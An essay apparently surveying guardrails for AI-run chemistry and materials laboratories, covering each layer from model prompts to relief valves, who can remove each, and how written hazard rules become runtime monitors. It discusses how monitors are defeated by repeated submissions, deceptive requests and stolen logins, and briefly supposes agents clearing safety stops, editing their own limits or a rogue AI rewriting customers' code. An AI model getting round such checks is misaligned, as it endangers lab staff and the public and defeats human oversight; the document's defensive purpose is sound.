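# Guardrails for autonomous chemical and materials synthesis, and whether they resist removal

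## Automated synthesis laboratories and the ways a guardrail can be removed

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists and materials scientists use these laboratories to search for better dyes, catalysts, battery materials and drug candidates, mostly by varying a recipe many times within bounds that a person has set. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) dates the first published example in reaction chemistry to 1988, when a system with a robotic arm and a light-absorption meter raised the yield of a reaction by adjusting its duration and the quantity of one ingredient. The software that chooses the experiments is now often a language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model to read documents, write code and call other software in pursuit of a goal.

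Such a laboratory may also handle flammable solvents, poisonous gases and heated or pressurized vessels. Equipment that can make one molecule can usually make others. A guardrail is any rule, check or device that stops the laboratory from doing something dangerous or forbidden. Examples include a thermal cut-out on a heater, a list of products that the laboratory will not make, and a chemist's signature on a plan. Many guardrails work well as long as nobody tries to defeat them. In adversarial removal, a person or a program deliberately disables, bypasses, rewrites or deceives the guardrail.

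### From a written goal to the next measurement

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) ran a routine experiment at the University of Toronto to find which oxidising agent, and how much of it, best converts a simple starting material into an organic dye.

The planner, the software that turns a scientific goal into a sequence of laboratory steps, was an agent that could read the goal as text in the project's records. It proposed 28 small reactions on one plastic plate (six oxidant systems at four strengths, plus four controls), and chemists reviewed the design. The agent also drafted the campaign's limits on what to optimise, which measurement method to use, how many samples to inject into the instrument and which wells of the plate to draw from. A researcher approved those limits and used a separate switch to allow the agent to act.

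*AgentChemist* (2026), a robotic chemistry platform, uses a simpler planner, a language model with written instructions that describe the other parts of the system, the task and the format of the answer. If a safety rule exists only in such instructions, no separate mechanism enforces it.

The orchestrator, the software that schedules steps and tracks the laboratory's state, sits between the planner and the instruments. In Toronto, two services shared this job. One confirmed that the requested sample existed, opened a record for the measurement, and put the request in a queue. The other reserved the instrument for that job, compared the requested method with an approved list, and checked that the instrument was ready. If a check failed, the agent got an error message and the instrument did nothing.

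The next layer is the driver, which translates commands into the operations of one instrument. It is good practice to prevent the planner from modifying this layer. *PUDA* (2026), a control system for self-driving laboratories, is designed so that an agent can choose a named command and set its parameters but cannot rewrite the device-control code while an experiment is running.

The instrument was a liquid chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer, which together separate a mixture and weigh its molecules. When a measurement finished, a background program copied the files into the project, updated the campaign's ledger and started a new turn of the agent. The agent looked for the dye's signature in the data and chose what to inject next. The longest stretch without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.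 It also flagged two wells as probable failed transfers, and neither gave usable data.

The physical run is weaker evidence of good judgement than it may seem, because the researcher had told the agent to measure every well. The agent chose the order of measurements and any repeats, but it could not skip a well. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the stored data through a simulated instrument and let the agent choose freely which wells to measure. It reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 injections for a random order.

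### What the machines do in 2026, and what people still do

Tobias and Wahab grade laboratories on a five-level scale adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. At Level 3, where they place most existing laboratories, the machine runs whole cycles of experiment and interpretation, and people intervene only for anomalies. A Level 4 machine also revises the hypotheses that a scientist gave it. A Level 5 machine would take a broad research goal and do all the remaining work itself, but none existed when they wrote in 2025.

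Work from 2026 has moved towards the top of that scale. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of the making, as well as the choosing and measuring that the dye study automated. The system prepared a 96-well plate of light-emitting nanoparticles. An agent wrote a protocol of 236 commands for a liquid-handling robot and tested it in a simulator. A robotic arm then carried the plate through 19 stages of transfer, sealing and loading into an optical reader. The system also writes new robot skills when an experiment needs one it lacks. A person supplied the starting information and approved the plan.

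Chemists have also begun using general-purpose commercial models in the laboratory. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a platform from the company Molecule.one took three days to produce an idea for a new reaction and a detailed plan to test it. A robotic laboratory ran the experiments, and chemists corrected the plan along the way. In a later round, the reaction worked in 37 of 96 attempts. The whole project took about a month.

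I would not be safe, though, to read general competence into any of this.

 

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that language-model agents have closed parts of the experimental loop inside a bounded apparatus. It also cites a 2025 study in which skill at answering questions about a field did not reliably carry over to laboratory work. A planner's test scores are therefore poor evidence of how safely it will run real equipment.

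People still set the goals, approve the plans, refill supplies, repair the machines and decide whether to believe the results. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a night at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test inorganic powders at roughly 100 times the pace of a human researcher. When a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the run, a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed and looks through the cameras. Checking the results matters as much as repairing the machines. The A-Lab's 2023 paper reported dozens of new materials and was corrected after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

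Each of these jobs comes with some kind of access. The student who can clear a fault from home has a remote login to the laboratory, and anyone who steals that login gets the same access.

### Accident, misuse and removal

An accident starts from a wrong plan or faulty equipment. In a mild case at the Molecule.one project, the first 384 experiments failed to give the expected result, and chemists then found that two ingredients present in nearly all of them were incompatible. Both the AI and the people who adjusted the plan had missed this. It only wasted a round of experiments, but a pair of ingredients that reacts violently could have passed the same review.

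*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective that Leong and colleagues published in *Nature Reviews Chemistry* in 2025, is explicitly concerned with accidents. It compares these laboratories with cars and other autonomous technologies, and argues that research must prioritize safety as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes, since possible accidents range from near misses to catastrophes. The comparison with cars works well for accidents, because a car and a robot arm both meet conditions that their designers did not foresee. It is less helpful for misuse, because a car maker can mostly ignore where the passenger wants to go, while in a synthesis laboratory the product a user requests may be the only danger.

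Misuse means that someone deliberately uses the laboratory to get a dangerous product, which can happen without any malfunction. The developers of Coscientist, an early language-model chemist, tested this by asking it for routes to illicit compounds. Tobias and Wahab report that the developers concluded the system lowered the barrier for ill-intentioned people with little training, and that it would be safer in fully monitored commercial laboratories than on machines that are merely connected to a network. *Prioritizing Safeguarding over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks of science agents by the user's intent, the scientific domain and the effect on the surroundings.

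Removing a guardrail takes away the protection against either of these. It may do no immediate harm, and the motive may be innocent. About 20 minutes after approving the dye campaign, the Toronto researcher decided to measure every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval procedure. Nothing dangerous followed, and the campaign used only 20 injections, which the old limit allowed. But the episode showed that anyone with the same access could bypass approval, whatever their motive.

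A guardrail that works well against accidents can be weak against the other two failures, partly because it usually monitors physical quantities such as temperature, pressure or the force on a robot's gripper. Someone carefully making a forbidden product will keep all of these in range, because a runaway reaction would ruin the product.

A monitor's miss rate offers less reassurance against deliberate misuse than against honest mistakes. If a monitor misses one dangerous plan in a thousand, it cuts the number of dangerous plans that get through by mistake by a factor of 1,000. But if someone deliberately submits 1,000 dangerous plans, each with the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A person who learns from each refusal should do better. Similarly, two independent monitors that each miss one plan in a hundred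 will together miss one in ten thousand, but that protection is lost if a single administrator's password can turn off both.

### Who could remove a guardrail

Five parties have some way of reaching a laboratory's guardrails. What each can normally touch varies from site to site, but the usual pattern is this:

| Party | Normally reaches | Normally does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user | The written goal, the order, the results | The room, the driver code, the limits for other users |
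| Agent | The plan, named commands and their parameters, sometimes code of its own | Limits that need a person's approval, hard-wired devices |
| Operator or maintainer | The room, the instruments, settings, service modes | The laboratory's policy, records held elsewhere |
| Owner | Everything on site, including the policy and the staff | Records and permissions in outside hands |
| Outside intruder | Nothing by right; in practice, whatever a stolen account reaches | Devices with no network connection |

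The remote user matters most in a cloud laboratory, a company that sells remote control of its equipment by subscription. Such a user can rarely switch anything off and has to rely on deception, such as lying about an experiment's purpose. Deception is easier at a distance because, as Tobias and Wahab point out, someone who understands the experiment is less likely to be watching it, and so less likely to step in.

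In 2025 Tobias and Wahab judged that most of the AI systems then running laboratories were too specialised to escape their constraints, but warned that general-purpose models could change this. Such models are now in use, as in the Molecule.one project. In GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, an interviewee named Cong argues that a rogue AI would still need a human accomplice for the physical steps of making a virus. That may be true for viruses, but the argument is weaker for a synthesis laboratory where an agent already directs the pipettes and the robotic arm, as in the work of Bai and colleagues.

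An agent can also run into a guardrail without any real intent to bypass it. In the first 52 minutes of the Toronto campaign, the software issued 12 automatic refusals. One blocked a request to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on agent execution. This looks like an ordinary mistake in the order of steps, but the same check also has to stop deliberate attempts.

Operators and maintainers have the most everyday access, because repairing a machine requires opening it, and some repairs require running it with a protection off. When they remove a guardrail, it is usually to get the work done. Owners are even harder to restrain, since they can decide never to install the guardrail at all. Only outsiders can restrain an owner, whether a supplier, a customer, a regulator or a court. Tobias and Wahab emphasize the courts, arguing that legal liability deters only while a named person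 is accountable for what the laboratory does.

An intruder who logs in with someone else's password gets that person's access, whether that person is a remote customer or a maintainer. The worst case is a laboratory where one central AI service runs everyone's experiments. Tobias and Wahab imagine such a service going rogue and rewriting many customers' code at once, and a person who took control of it could do the same. No cloud laboratory offered the public such a service when Tobias and Wahab wrote.

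### Judging resistance

Whether a guardrail resists removal depends on four questions, and each of them has an answer that an inspector can check.

The written rules on who can change a guardrail may differ from the permissions set in the database, as they did in Toronto. Tobias and Wahab want laboratories to seal plans and code against alteration once a person has approved them. Bai and colleagues built a version of this. They recorded a cryptographic hash of the reviewed protocol, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the file changes, and set a gateway to reject any protocol with a different hash. An agent therefore gains nothing by editing the file after review, but the protection still depends on who can reconfigure the gateway.

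A guardrail that depends on the component it restrains can fail along with it. For example, an interlock prevents an operation unless a safety condition is met, such as a closed door. If the planner's own software reports whether the door is closed, one fault or one intruder can defeat both the planner and the interlock. In the system of Bai and colleagues, one agent writes the runtime guardrails that every physical command passes through. It identifies hazards using a simulated copy of the laboratory built by another agent, so an error in the copy could cause errors in both the plan and the guardrails. The robot's force sensors and the separate control that lets a person stop the whole workflow depend much less on the agents' reasoning.

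*Does the guardrail fail to a safe state?* If the laboratory keeps running unprotected after someone cuts a cable or the monitoring program crashes, the guardrail is easy to remove. If the laboratory stops instead, a person who wanted a forbidden product gains nothing, although a saboteur who only wanted to halt the work succeeds easily. Stopping is also not always safe, because a reaction that needs constant cooling can become more dangerous when the pumps stop. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* accordingly recommends that laboratories that run unattended have documented limits and a formal safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It also supports testing the stop functions themselves.

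The Toronto system keeps an ordered trace of the agent's calls, their arguments and their results. The trace helps people notice that a guardrail has been removed only if the change passes through a route the system records and somebody reads the trace. Tobias and Wahab recommend alarms for unauthorised access, and a supervisor with the power to end an experiment when an AI system tries to conceal or falsify its details. If the only responsible person is asleep during an overnight run, detection depends mostly on the alarm.

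## Choosing where in the laboratory to put the guardrail

How well a guardrail does on those four questions depends largely on where it sits. A request enters a self-driving laboratory as a written goal and ends as motor movements and heater currents, losing information about its purpose along the way. The planner may receive a request for a particular dye, while the driver of the liquid handler receives only a volume and two positions. A guardrail near the planner can therefore act on the purpose of an experiment, but one near the hardware can act only on quantities such as temperature, pressure and position.

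More people can influence a guardrail in a language model than one in the laboratory hardware. Anyone who can type a request has some influence over the model, but changing a pressure-relief valve takes a person in the room with a spanner.

### The model's training and instructions

A model's developer trains it to refuse some requests. The laboratory then adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The model has more information than any other layer: the stated goal, the whole conversation and a broad knowledge of chemistry. It may therefore recognise that a requested molecule is a poison or that two ingredients react violently, and it can decline to write the plan.

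In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that relies heavily on such instructions to turn a chemist's request into a protocol for Big Kahuna, a commercial liquid-handling robot. The system prompt lists vial sizes, permitted types of step, parameter limits and good practice such as capping volatile solvents. In their introduction, Panapitiya and colleagues count validation against the robot's hardware constraints among the system's guardrails. But in the architecture they describe, the model receives those constraints as written instructions, without a formal schema or a validation program. They warn that this does not guarantee compliance, especially in long conversations, with ambiguous requests or in unusual cases.

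In their tests, for example, configurations with stronger reasoning kept splitting the addition of water into several steps, against explicit instructions in both the system prompt and the self-checks. The extra steps were inefficient rather than dangerous, but a temperature limit in the same prompt would have been no more strictly enforced than the instruction about water.

Nearly everyone can affect this layer. An owner can switch to another model, and an operator with access to the system prompt, or an intruder using that operator's account, can delete a limit from it. A remote user normally cannot edit the prompt but may mislead the model with their own text, which is sent alongside it. The agent can also lose track of an instruction without anyone interfering. The company that supplies the model, which is not one of the five parties, can change the model's behaviour too. *General-Purpose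 Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review, warns that closed-source models evolve unpredictably and that small changes to a prompt give different results.

Panapitiya and colleagues ran their tests on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are old models by late 2026. Newer models presumably follow instructions better, which should reduce accidental mistakes but doesn't change who can edit the prompt.

### The planner's self-checks

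Reviewing a plan after it is written can catch some of its errors. Panapitiya and colleagues added a review step because the model tended to stop following the system prompt during long conversations. A separate agent reviews the planner's final steps before the user sees them.

The review has two versions. In the guided version, the model answers a fixed series of narrow questions about the protocol:

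- whether it adds each chemical in as few steps as possible
- whether the units are right
- whether it leaves enough time for heating and stirring
- whether it uses the correct plates
- whether the solvents and their volumes are suitable
- whether it describes transfers between plates accurately
- whether each addition has the right structure and labels

The question closest to chemical safety is whether the solvents suit the reaction. The list has no question about whether the mixture could overheat, release a poisonous gas or yield a forbidden product. In the unguided version, the model receives the system prompt, the entire conversation and the protocol, and looks for any mistake. It may revise the protocol up to five times and stops when it finds nothing more to correct.

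Panapitiya and colleagues ran 20 configurations of the system ten times each on five benchmark experiments. They compared the amount *X* of every chemical in every vial with the amount in an expert's protocol, using a normalised error:

nRMSE = √(mean of (*X*_generated − *X*_expert)²) ÷ (largest *X*_expert − smallest *X*_expert)

The best configuration, which included guided checks, had an error of about 0.03, or 3% of the range of amounts in the expert's protocol. Unguided checks cut the error by 37% in the simplest configuration and by more than half in the others, but made the list of steps less accurate, while guided checks improved it. So self-checks help prevent mistakes, at least in the amounts and the procedure.

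Guardrails are less reliable when the checker shares the planner's misunderstanding. In one benchmark, the planner had to calculate with a 28% ammonia solution but gave the calculation tool only the name "ammonia", so the tool returned a concentration for the wrong material. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a more worrying case from a catalysis campaign, where a language model made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

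Omissions are another weak point. The AutoLabs planner left out the step of cooling the plate to 25 °C after the reaction about half the time when the request did not mention it, but almost never when it did. A reviewer, human or automated, who concentrates on the steps listed can easily pass a plan with one missing. AutoLabs requires a person to verify the protocol before the robot runs it, and Panapitiya and colleagues asked an experienced systems engineer to get the most accurate protocol possible. The engineer corrected many errors but missed that stirring commands were absent and that caps and stirring rates were on the wrong plates. Because this was only one engineer, the result is weak evidence of how often experts miss such errors.

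It also matters whether the check is compulsory. AutoLabs runs its self-checks automatically when the final steps appear. Its calculation tools were optional, and the configurations with the strongest reasoning rarely used them. A laboratory that gives its planner an optional hazard-lookup tool should expect similarly low use, and should run the lookup automatically instead.

Operators and owners who configure the planner can switch off its self-checks, just as they can change its system prompt. Remote users can't switch them off, but the unguided check reads the whole conversation, so a user's false account of the experiment's purpose reaches the checker as well as the planner.

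### The orchestrator

AutoLabs passes the checked steps to rule-based code, which translates them into the robot's file format. A guardrail placed at or after this step does not need a language model.

The orchestrator holds the laboratory's records of samples, instruments, users and jobs. It is also the lowest layer where the whole experiment is still in one place, so it offers the last good opportunity to check what the experiment is for. It can compare a plan with the operating domain, the written set of conditions (substances, temperatures, volumes and equipment) under which the laboratory allows autonomous operation. It can then reject the plan, hold it for a signature or send it back for revision.

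Someone has to translate the plan into terms that such a check can use, because an instruction like "heat gently" contains no number. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* lists this translation as an open challenge and calls for validation layers that detect impossible or hazardous actions before the hardware moves.

Möller and colleagues built a working example for one machine. Their agent runs optimisation campaigns on RoboChem-Flex, a robot for flow chemistry, in which reagents react as they pass through a reactor. RoBridge, a service on the robot's computer, sits between the agent and the robot. It allows one active campaign at a time, rejects requests that conflict with its record of the robot's state, and compares proposed conditions with what the machine can currently do. Before any chemistry begins, a technician who has authenticated locally must certify that the right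 vials are in the right places.

The agent makes its own comparison before it sends a request, so an invalid request has to get past two checks. The arrangement's resistance, however, comes from keeping the optimisation history in one service and the robot's safety state in RoBridge. A confused or deceived agent can send a bad request, but RoBridge checks it against a state that the agent does not keep. The technician's certificate adds something no software check could supply, because a vial's position in a database does not prove what the vial contains. The certificate should stop a remote user or an intruder from starting chemistry unaided, but it does nothing against a dishonest technician.

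In the same project, the agent ran a supervisor program that would halt the campaign after five consecutive experiments with no detectable product, since a run of failures suggests a broken instrument. This guardrail was useful because the campaign lasted more than five days and often ran unattended overnight. A count of safety faults, however, belongs with the robot's safety state rather than with the agent, because it protects the laboratory only if a restart does not reset it and the agent cannot change the threshold.

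*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed framework for protecting self-driving laboratories, also puts its main guardrail at this level. It divides the laboratory into three layers. A planning layer, usually in the cloud, uses AI models to write plans. A middle layer turns the plans into sequences of operations and contains the safety kernel, a small trusted program that makes every safety-critical decision. An execution layer runs the hardware. The kernel checks each operation against the operating domain, tests it in a simulated copy of the laboratory and then gives or withholds final permission. A transaction protocol links these steps so that nothing physical happens before the checks succeed.

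The kernel is small so that engineers can examine it thoroughly. A planner built on a language model is far too large for anyone to prove much about it, but a program that compares numbers with limits may be simple enough to verify. A small kernel also gives the laboratory one place to lock and monitor, though whoever controls the kernel controls every decision made there.

*Safe-SDL* bases its argument on existing systems and does not measure a new one. It draws on UniLabOS, which separates AI reasoning in the cloud from execution on local hardware, and on Osprey, which requires a person to approve a plan before it reaches any hardware. In its most vivid example, a planner issued a command to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, the kernel rejected the command, and the planner then proposed adding the catalyst slowly over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL*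 calls this a documented intervention but gives no date for it and cites no record of the run, so the example is best read as an illustration of how the kernel should work.

The orchestrator's record of what happened in the laboratory can also be wrong. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that gave an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system recorded a success and went on to the next reaction. Any check that relied on that record would have made the same error. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

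The owner, operators with administrator rights, and anyone who steals an administrator's account can change the orchestrator's rules. Remote users and agents normally cannot. But the Toronto researcher who raised an injection limit did so by editing the campaign's record directly, and an agent with write access to that record could have done the same.

### The driver

Commands that reach the driver carry little information about the chemistry. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of an instruction to transfer 10 microlitres between vessels. For the pipetting robot, this becomes a movement along each of three axes, then a withdrawal along each in reverse order, with limits on speed, acceleration and position. A driver can block a movement that would hit something or a temperature above the heater's rating, but it normally has no information about what the liquid is or why it is being moved.

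*PUDA* treats the driver as the main boundary between the agent and the hardware. Engineers make some of a driver's functions public commands and keep the rest, including unsafe internal operations, private. Before anything reaches the hardware, the software checks that each command in the agent's protocol exists, has the required inputs of the right type, and uses values within the allowed range. A laboratory can also require human approval for commands that heat a reactor or apply a voltage.

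Between runs, the ban on rewriting driver code lapses and a coding agent may modify a driver. The new version joins the list of commands after it passes review and the service restarts. *PUDA* accurately describes this constraint as "temporal and procedural". Much of the protection therefore comes from the reviewer. If the reviewer approves an agent's edits without reading them, the agent in effect sets its own limits.

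It also matters which computers the software runs on. In *PUDA*'s smallest installation, the agent, the messaging system and the drivers all run on one computer, and an operator may ask a coding agent to install the software and start the drivers. An agent with that much access may be able to change files that it is only supposed to call. *PUDA* recommends this layout for testing and development, and encourages laboratories to spread the services over several computers for routine work. Spreading them out is also more secure, provided the agent has no login on the computers that hold the drivers. *PUDA* reports no test of this separation, and it leaves chemical safety to range checks, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval.

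*PUDA* lets an agent reset a device after an error if engineers have provided a reset command. This is useful when a pump has lost its connection, but if the device stopped because it was too hot, the same command would let the agent clear a safety stop by itself. Engineers can prevent this by leaving safety stops out of the reset command, so that a person has to clear them at the machine.

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard also works at this level. It is a shared specification for drivers, available as a research preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. The user describes each device in plain-language notes called tags, or provides the same information by answering an agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply.

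Anthropic's announcement does not specify who may edit the tags or the limits afterwards. This leaves open the most important question about removal, especially where an agent helped write the description that the limits come from. A laboratory that adopts the standard would need to settle this itself, for example by having a named person approve the generated limits and storing them where the agent has no write access.

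Putting limits in the driver still has an advantage, because they can cover every way the standard lets agents reach a device: a common protocol for connecting models to tools, the command line, and code files. Agents can also write scripts that chain commands across several devices and run without the model reasoning at each step. The planner may not be checking anything while such a script runs, so the driver has to check the commands.

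The early trials also suggest a reason not to let an agent edit the limits. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Claude to recognise that certain errors came from foam in the samples, not software bugs. An agent that mistakes a physical fault for a bug may try to fix the software, and if it can edit the limits, it might change the one that stopped it.

*PUDA* cites a 2026 article in *Nature Synthesis*, *Self-driving laboratories need an autonomy safety harness*, by Linjiang Chen and colleagues. As *PUDA* summarises it, the article calls for a harness that connects an AI system's intentions to executable experiments, monitored actions and trustworthy evidence. A driver can supply only part of this harness, because the commands it receives don't include the intentions behind them.

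### The safety controller

A safety controller is a separate, simple controller used only to bring equipment to a safe state. It might read a temperature, a pressure and a door switch, and be able to cut the heater, close a feed valve and keep the coolant flowing. It doesn't need the experimental plan and receives no description of the experiment, so a false description cannot affect it.

Some processes require automatic protection. *Safe-SDL* mentions flash Joule heating, which makes materials with a burst of electric current and passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Neither a person watching a screen nor a language model that takes seconds to answer can intervene in time.

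*Safe-SDL* proposes control barrier functions for this final software check. A control barrier function measures how far the system is from a safety limit, and the controller uses it to restrict how fast the system may approach that limit. The paper's architecture diagram places the function in the middle layer with the safety kernel, but the text places it in the execution layer, on dedicated hardware with verified firmware. The difference may be small for an honest mistake but is large for deliberate removal. Dedicated hardware is the better choice because an administrator who can disable the kernel could also disable everything else that runs beside it.

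Because a safety controller is small, engineers can sometimes prove that it meets a requirement. *Safe-SDL* cites Safe-ROS, a robot-control architecture whose safety functions are verified this way. Engineers first write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen over time. For instance, whenever a sensor detects an obstacle within a set radius, the robot must stop within a set time. A program called a model checker then explores every sequence of inputs that the model of the controller allows. It either confirms that the requirement holds for all of them or produces a sequence that breaks it. Such counterexamples often expose boundary cases that ordinary testing would miss.

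The method works only for small programs, because the number of possible states grows quickly with each added variable. A controller with 20 on-off variables has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Temperatures and positions vary continuously, so engineers have to approximate them in discrete steps, and the approximation may differ from the real machine. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that the verified part is typically a small fraction of a system's code. Sensor drivers and communications usually get only conventional testing.

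A proof of this kind is strong evidence that the design has no errors, but only weak evidence that nobody has removed the guardrail. It applies to the code that the checker analysed and assumes that the sensors report correctly. Somebody still has to confirm that the controller is running that code and that its sensors are still connected.

The owner, or a maintainer with the right tools, can change a safety controller. The other three parties should be unable to reach it, but only if new settings must be entered through a local connection. A controller that takes its settings over the laboratory network loses much of the advantage of being separate.

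The instrument controllers have little information about the people in the room. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses stations with colour, depth and infrared cameras to monitor for fires, missing protective equipment, and workers who may have had an accident or a medical emergency. Fire is a particular concern near mobile robots because they carry flammable lithium batteries. Because Chemist Eye relies on a model to interpret images, it works better as an additional reason to stop than as a replacement for a simple controller.

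### Physical limits

The lowest layer needs no software. A pressure-relief valve opens when the pressure exceeds a set value. A hard-wired interlock cuts the current to a heater when a door opens or a temperature switch trips. Each device responds to one quantity.

The design of the equipment can also make some dangers impossible. *Safe-SDL* lists capping the total energy available, providing enough thermal mass to absorb the heat if cooling fails completely, and using inert gas to prevent oxidation. Suppose, for example, that a small heater delivers at most 20 watts and the vessel loses 0.2 watts for every degree above room temperature. The heater alone cannot hold the vessel more than 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 degrees above room temperature, whatever command the software sends. A reaction that produces its own heat could still make the vessel hotter, so the small heater protects against a bad command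 but not a runaway reaction.

Restricted reagent stocks, unlike the other physical limits, affect what the laboratory can make. A robot cannot add a substance that is not in the building or is locked in a cabinet until a person releases it. This holds even if a remote user, an agent or an intruder has taken over all of the software. The protection is coarse, though, because ordinary reagents have many uses, and a stock list strict enough to rule out every dangerous product would also rule out much legitimate chemistry. The protection also relies on correct labels. *Safe-SDL* cites incidents, reported by self-driving laboratories, in which misidentified materials led to incompatible combinations.

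Operators, maintainers and owners can change all of these limits because they can enter the room, replace a valve or order a new chemical. Physical limits therefore protect much better against people at a distance than against staff.

### Matching each rule to a layer

*Safe-SDL* argues that no single failure can cause physical harm without passing several independent layers of protection. If the planner generates a dangerous protocol, the orchestrator should catch it, and if the orchestrator has a bug, the execution layer should. This argument is convincing for overheating, because every layer can have its own temperature limit.

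It is much less convincing for misuse, because interlocks, safety controllers and typical drivers cannot detect a forbidden product. If the planner and the orchestrator both accept a request for one, the only remaining protection is the limit on which chemicals are in stock. A laboratory with six layers of protection against fire may therefore have only three against a dishonest customer, and the planner is the easiest of the three to bypass with persuasive wording.

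A sensible rule is to put each limit at the lowest layer that has the information to apply it. Pressure limits belong in hardware, and speed and position limits belong in the driver. Rules about which substances may come into contact belong in the orchestrator, which has the inventory. A check on the product needs the whole plan, so it belongs in the orchestrator too, or in a separate service that the orchestrator must consult. The planner can run the same check earlier to save time, but the laboratory should not rely on that earlier check. Whoever configures the planner should not have permission to change the product check.

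The main drawback of low placement is rigidity. A fixed cut-out at 80 °C that protects one reaction will block a later one that needs 100 °C. Staff then have a good reason to remove the cut-out, and they may not put it back. It usually works better to combine a hardware limit, set by what the vessel can withstand, with a tighter limit in the orchestrator for each experiment. Staff can then adjust the tighter limit through an ordinary approval without changing the hardware.

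The table below applies the four questions to each layer as laboratories might typically install it. The owner can change every layer except the training of a model that another company supplies.

| Layer | Who besides the owner can change it? | Does it depend on what it restrains? | Does it fail to a safe state? | Would anyone notice its removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and instructions | Model supplier and operators; users can influence it through text | Yes, entirely | No; the model simply writes the plan | Rarely, because the planner may look unchanged |
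| Planner's self-checks | Operators who configure the planner | Mostly; a similar model reads the same conversation | Only if the workflow blocks unchecked plans | If someone reads the logs of the checks |
| Orchestrator | Administrators, or an intruder with their account | Little, if it keeps its own records and permissions | Yes, if instruments accept commands from nowhere else | Usually, unless the change bypasses the logged route |
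| Driver | Engineers; in some designs an agent between runs, after review | Little, unless the agent shares its computer | Partly; it rejects bad commands, but after a crash the device may keep its last setting | If someone compares the running code with the reviewed version |
| Safety controller | Maintainers with the right tools | No, if it has its own sensors | Yes, if a lost signal or power cut triggers the safe state | Through regular tests or a tamper alarm |
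| Physical limits | Operators and maintainers in the room | No | Usually; a relief valve needs no power, though it can stick | On inspection, or when someone counts the stock |

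## Writing chemical hazards as rules a machine can check

An orchestrator can compare a plan with the laboratory's limits only if someone has written those limits in a form a program can evaluate. Most safety manuals don't help because they are written for people. "Do not overfill the flask" doesn't specify how full is too full, which actions count as filling, or what to do when the limit is near. A chemist fills in these details without thinking, but a program needs them stated explicitly.

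### From a sentence to a monitor

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, built a system that translates such sentences for laboratory robots. A language model, which I will call the translator, reads one sentence and fills in a form with six fields. An ordinary program then compiles the form into a runtime monitor, which checks each proposed action against the laboratory's current state and passes, changes or blocks it. In symbols:

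z = G(r)  and  v = E(compile(z), s, a)

Here r is the written rule, G the translator, z the completed form, s the state of the laboratory, a the proposed action, E the program that runs the monitor, and v the verdict. Only the translation uses the language model. The monitors run as ordinary code while the robot is working.

Suppose a 100 mL flask holds 70 mL of water, and the planner sends a command to add 40 mL. The manual's rule is "Do not fill a flask beyond its capacity." The completed form might look like this:

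| Field | Entry for the flask | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Container capacity | Selects a ready-made check from a library |
| Substances or objects | Any liquid; this flask, capacity 100 mL | Ties the rule to things the laboratory tracks |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix | Determines when the monitor is active |
| Condition | Volume present + volume added ≤ 100 mL | Gives the monitor something to calculate |
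| Severity | Medium | Sets the priority of the log entry and helps determine the response |
| Response | Block | Determines what happens to the command |

The monitor adds 70 and 40, gets 110, and blocks the command before any water moves. It has to check the volume the flask would hold after the action, because the present volume is safe. A monitor that checked only the present state would allow the command and raise the alarm only after the flask had overflowed.

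An error in any field can make the rule useless. If the list of actions leaves out rinsing, for example, the robot could overfill the flask with rinse water while the monitor is inactive. A chemist would probably set the limit in the condition at 80 mL to leave room for stirring. If the recorded volume can be wrong by 5 mL, the monitor should stop the robot at a recorded 75 mL.

When a command would break a rule, the monitor can block it or change it. With a limit of 80 mL, the monitor could cut the addition from 40 mL to 10 mL. The flask would not overflow, but the mixture would get only a quarter of the intended liquid, and later steps would still be designed for the full amount. Blocking is usually better for recipes. Changing the command works better for movement, because a robot arm can often do the same job more slowly.

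To rate severity, a laboratory can start with the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the international scheme behind the hazard statements on chemical labels. *MolSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for molecules designed by AI, sorts 68 GHS codes into five levels, the highest of which includes fatal poisons and explosives. These levels describe a substance by itself, but the danger of an action also depends on the quantity and on what the robot does. Overfilling a flask with a strong acid could injure someone, whereas overfilling it with water makes a puddle. The severity of the flask rule should therefore depend on the flask's contents.

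### The operating domain as a set of constraints

Many conditions like the one for the flask together make up the laboratory's operating domain. Let x be the state of the laboratory, meaning every volume, temperature, position and list of contents that it tracks. Each condition becomes a function c(x) that is zero or negative when the condition holds. The operating domain D is the set of states that satisfy all m conditions:

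D = {x : c₁(x) ≤ 0, c₂(x) ≤ 0, …, cₘ(x) ≤ 0}

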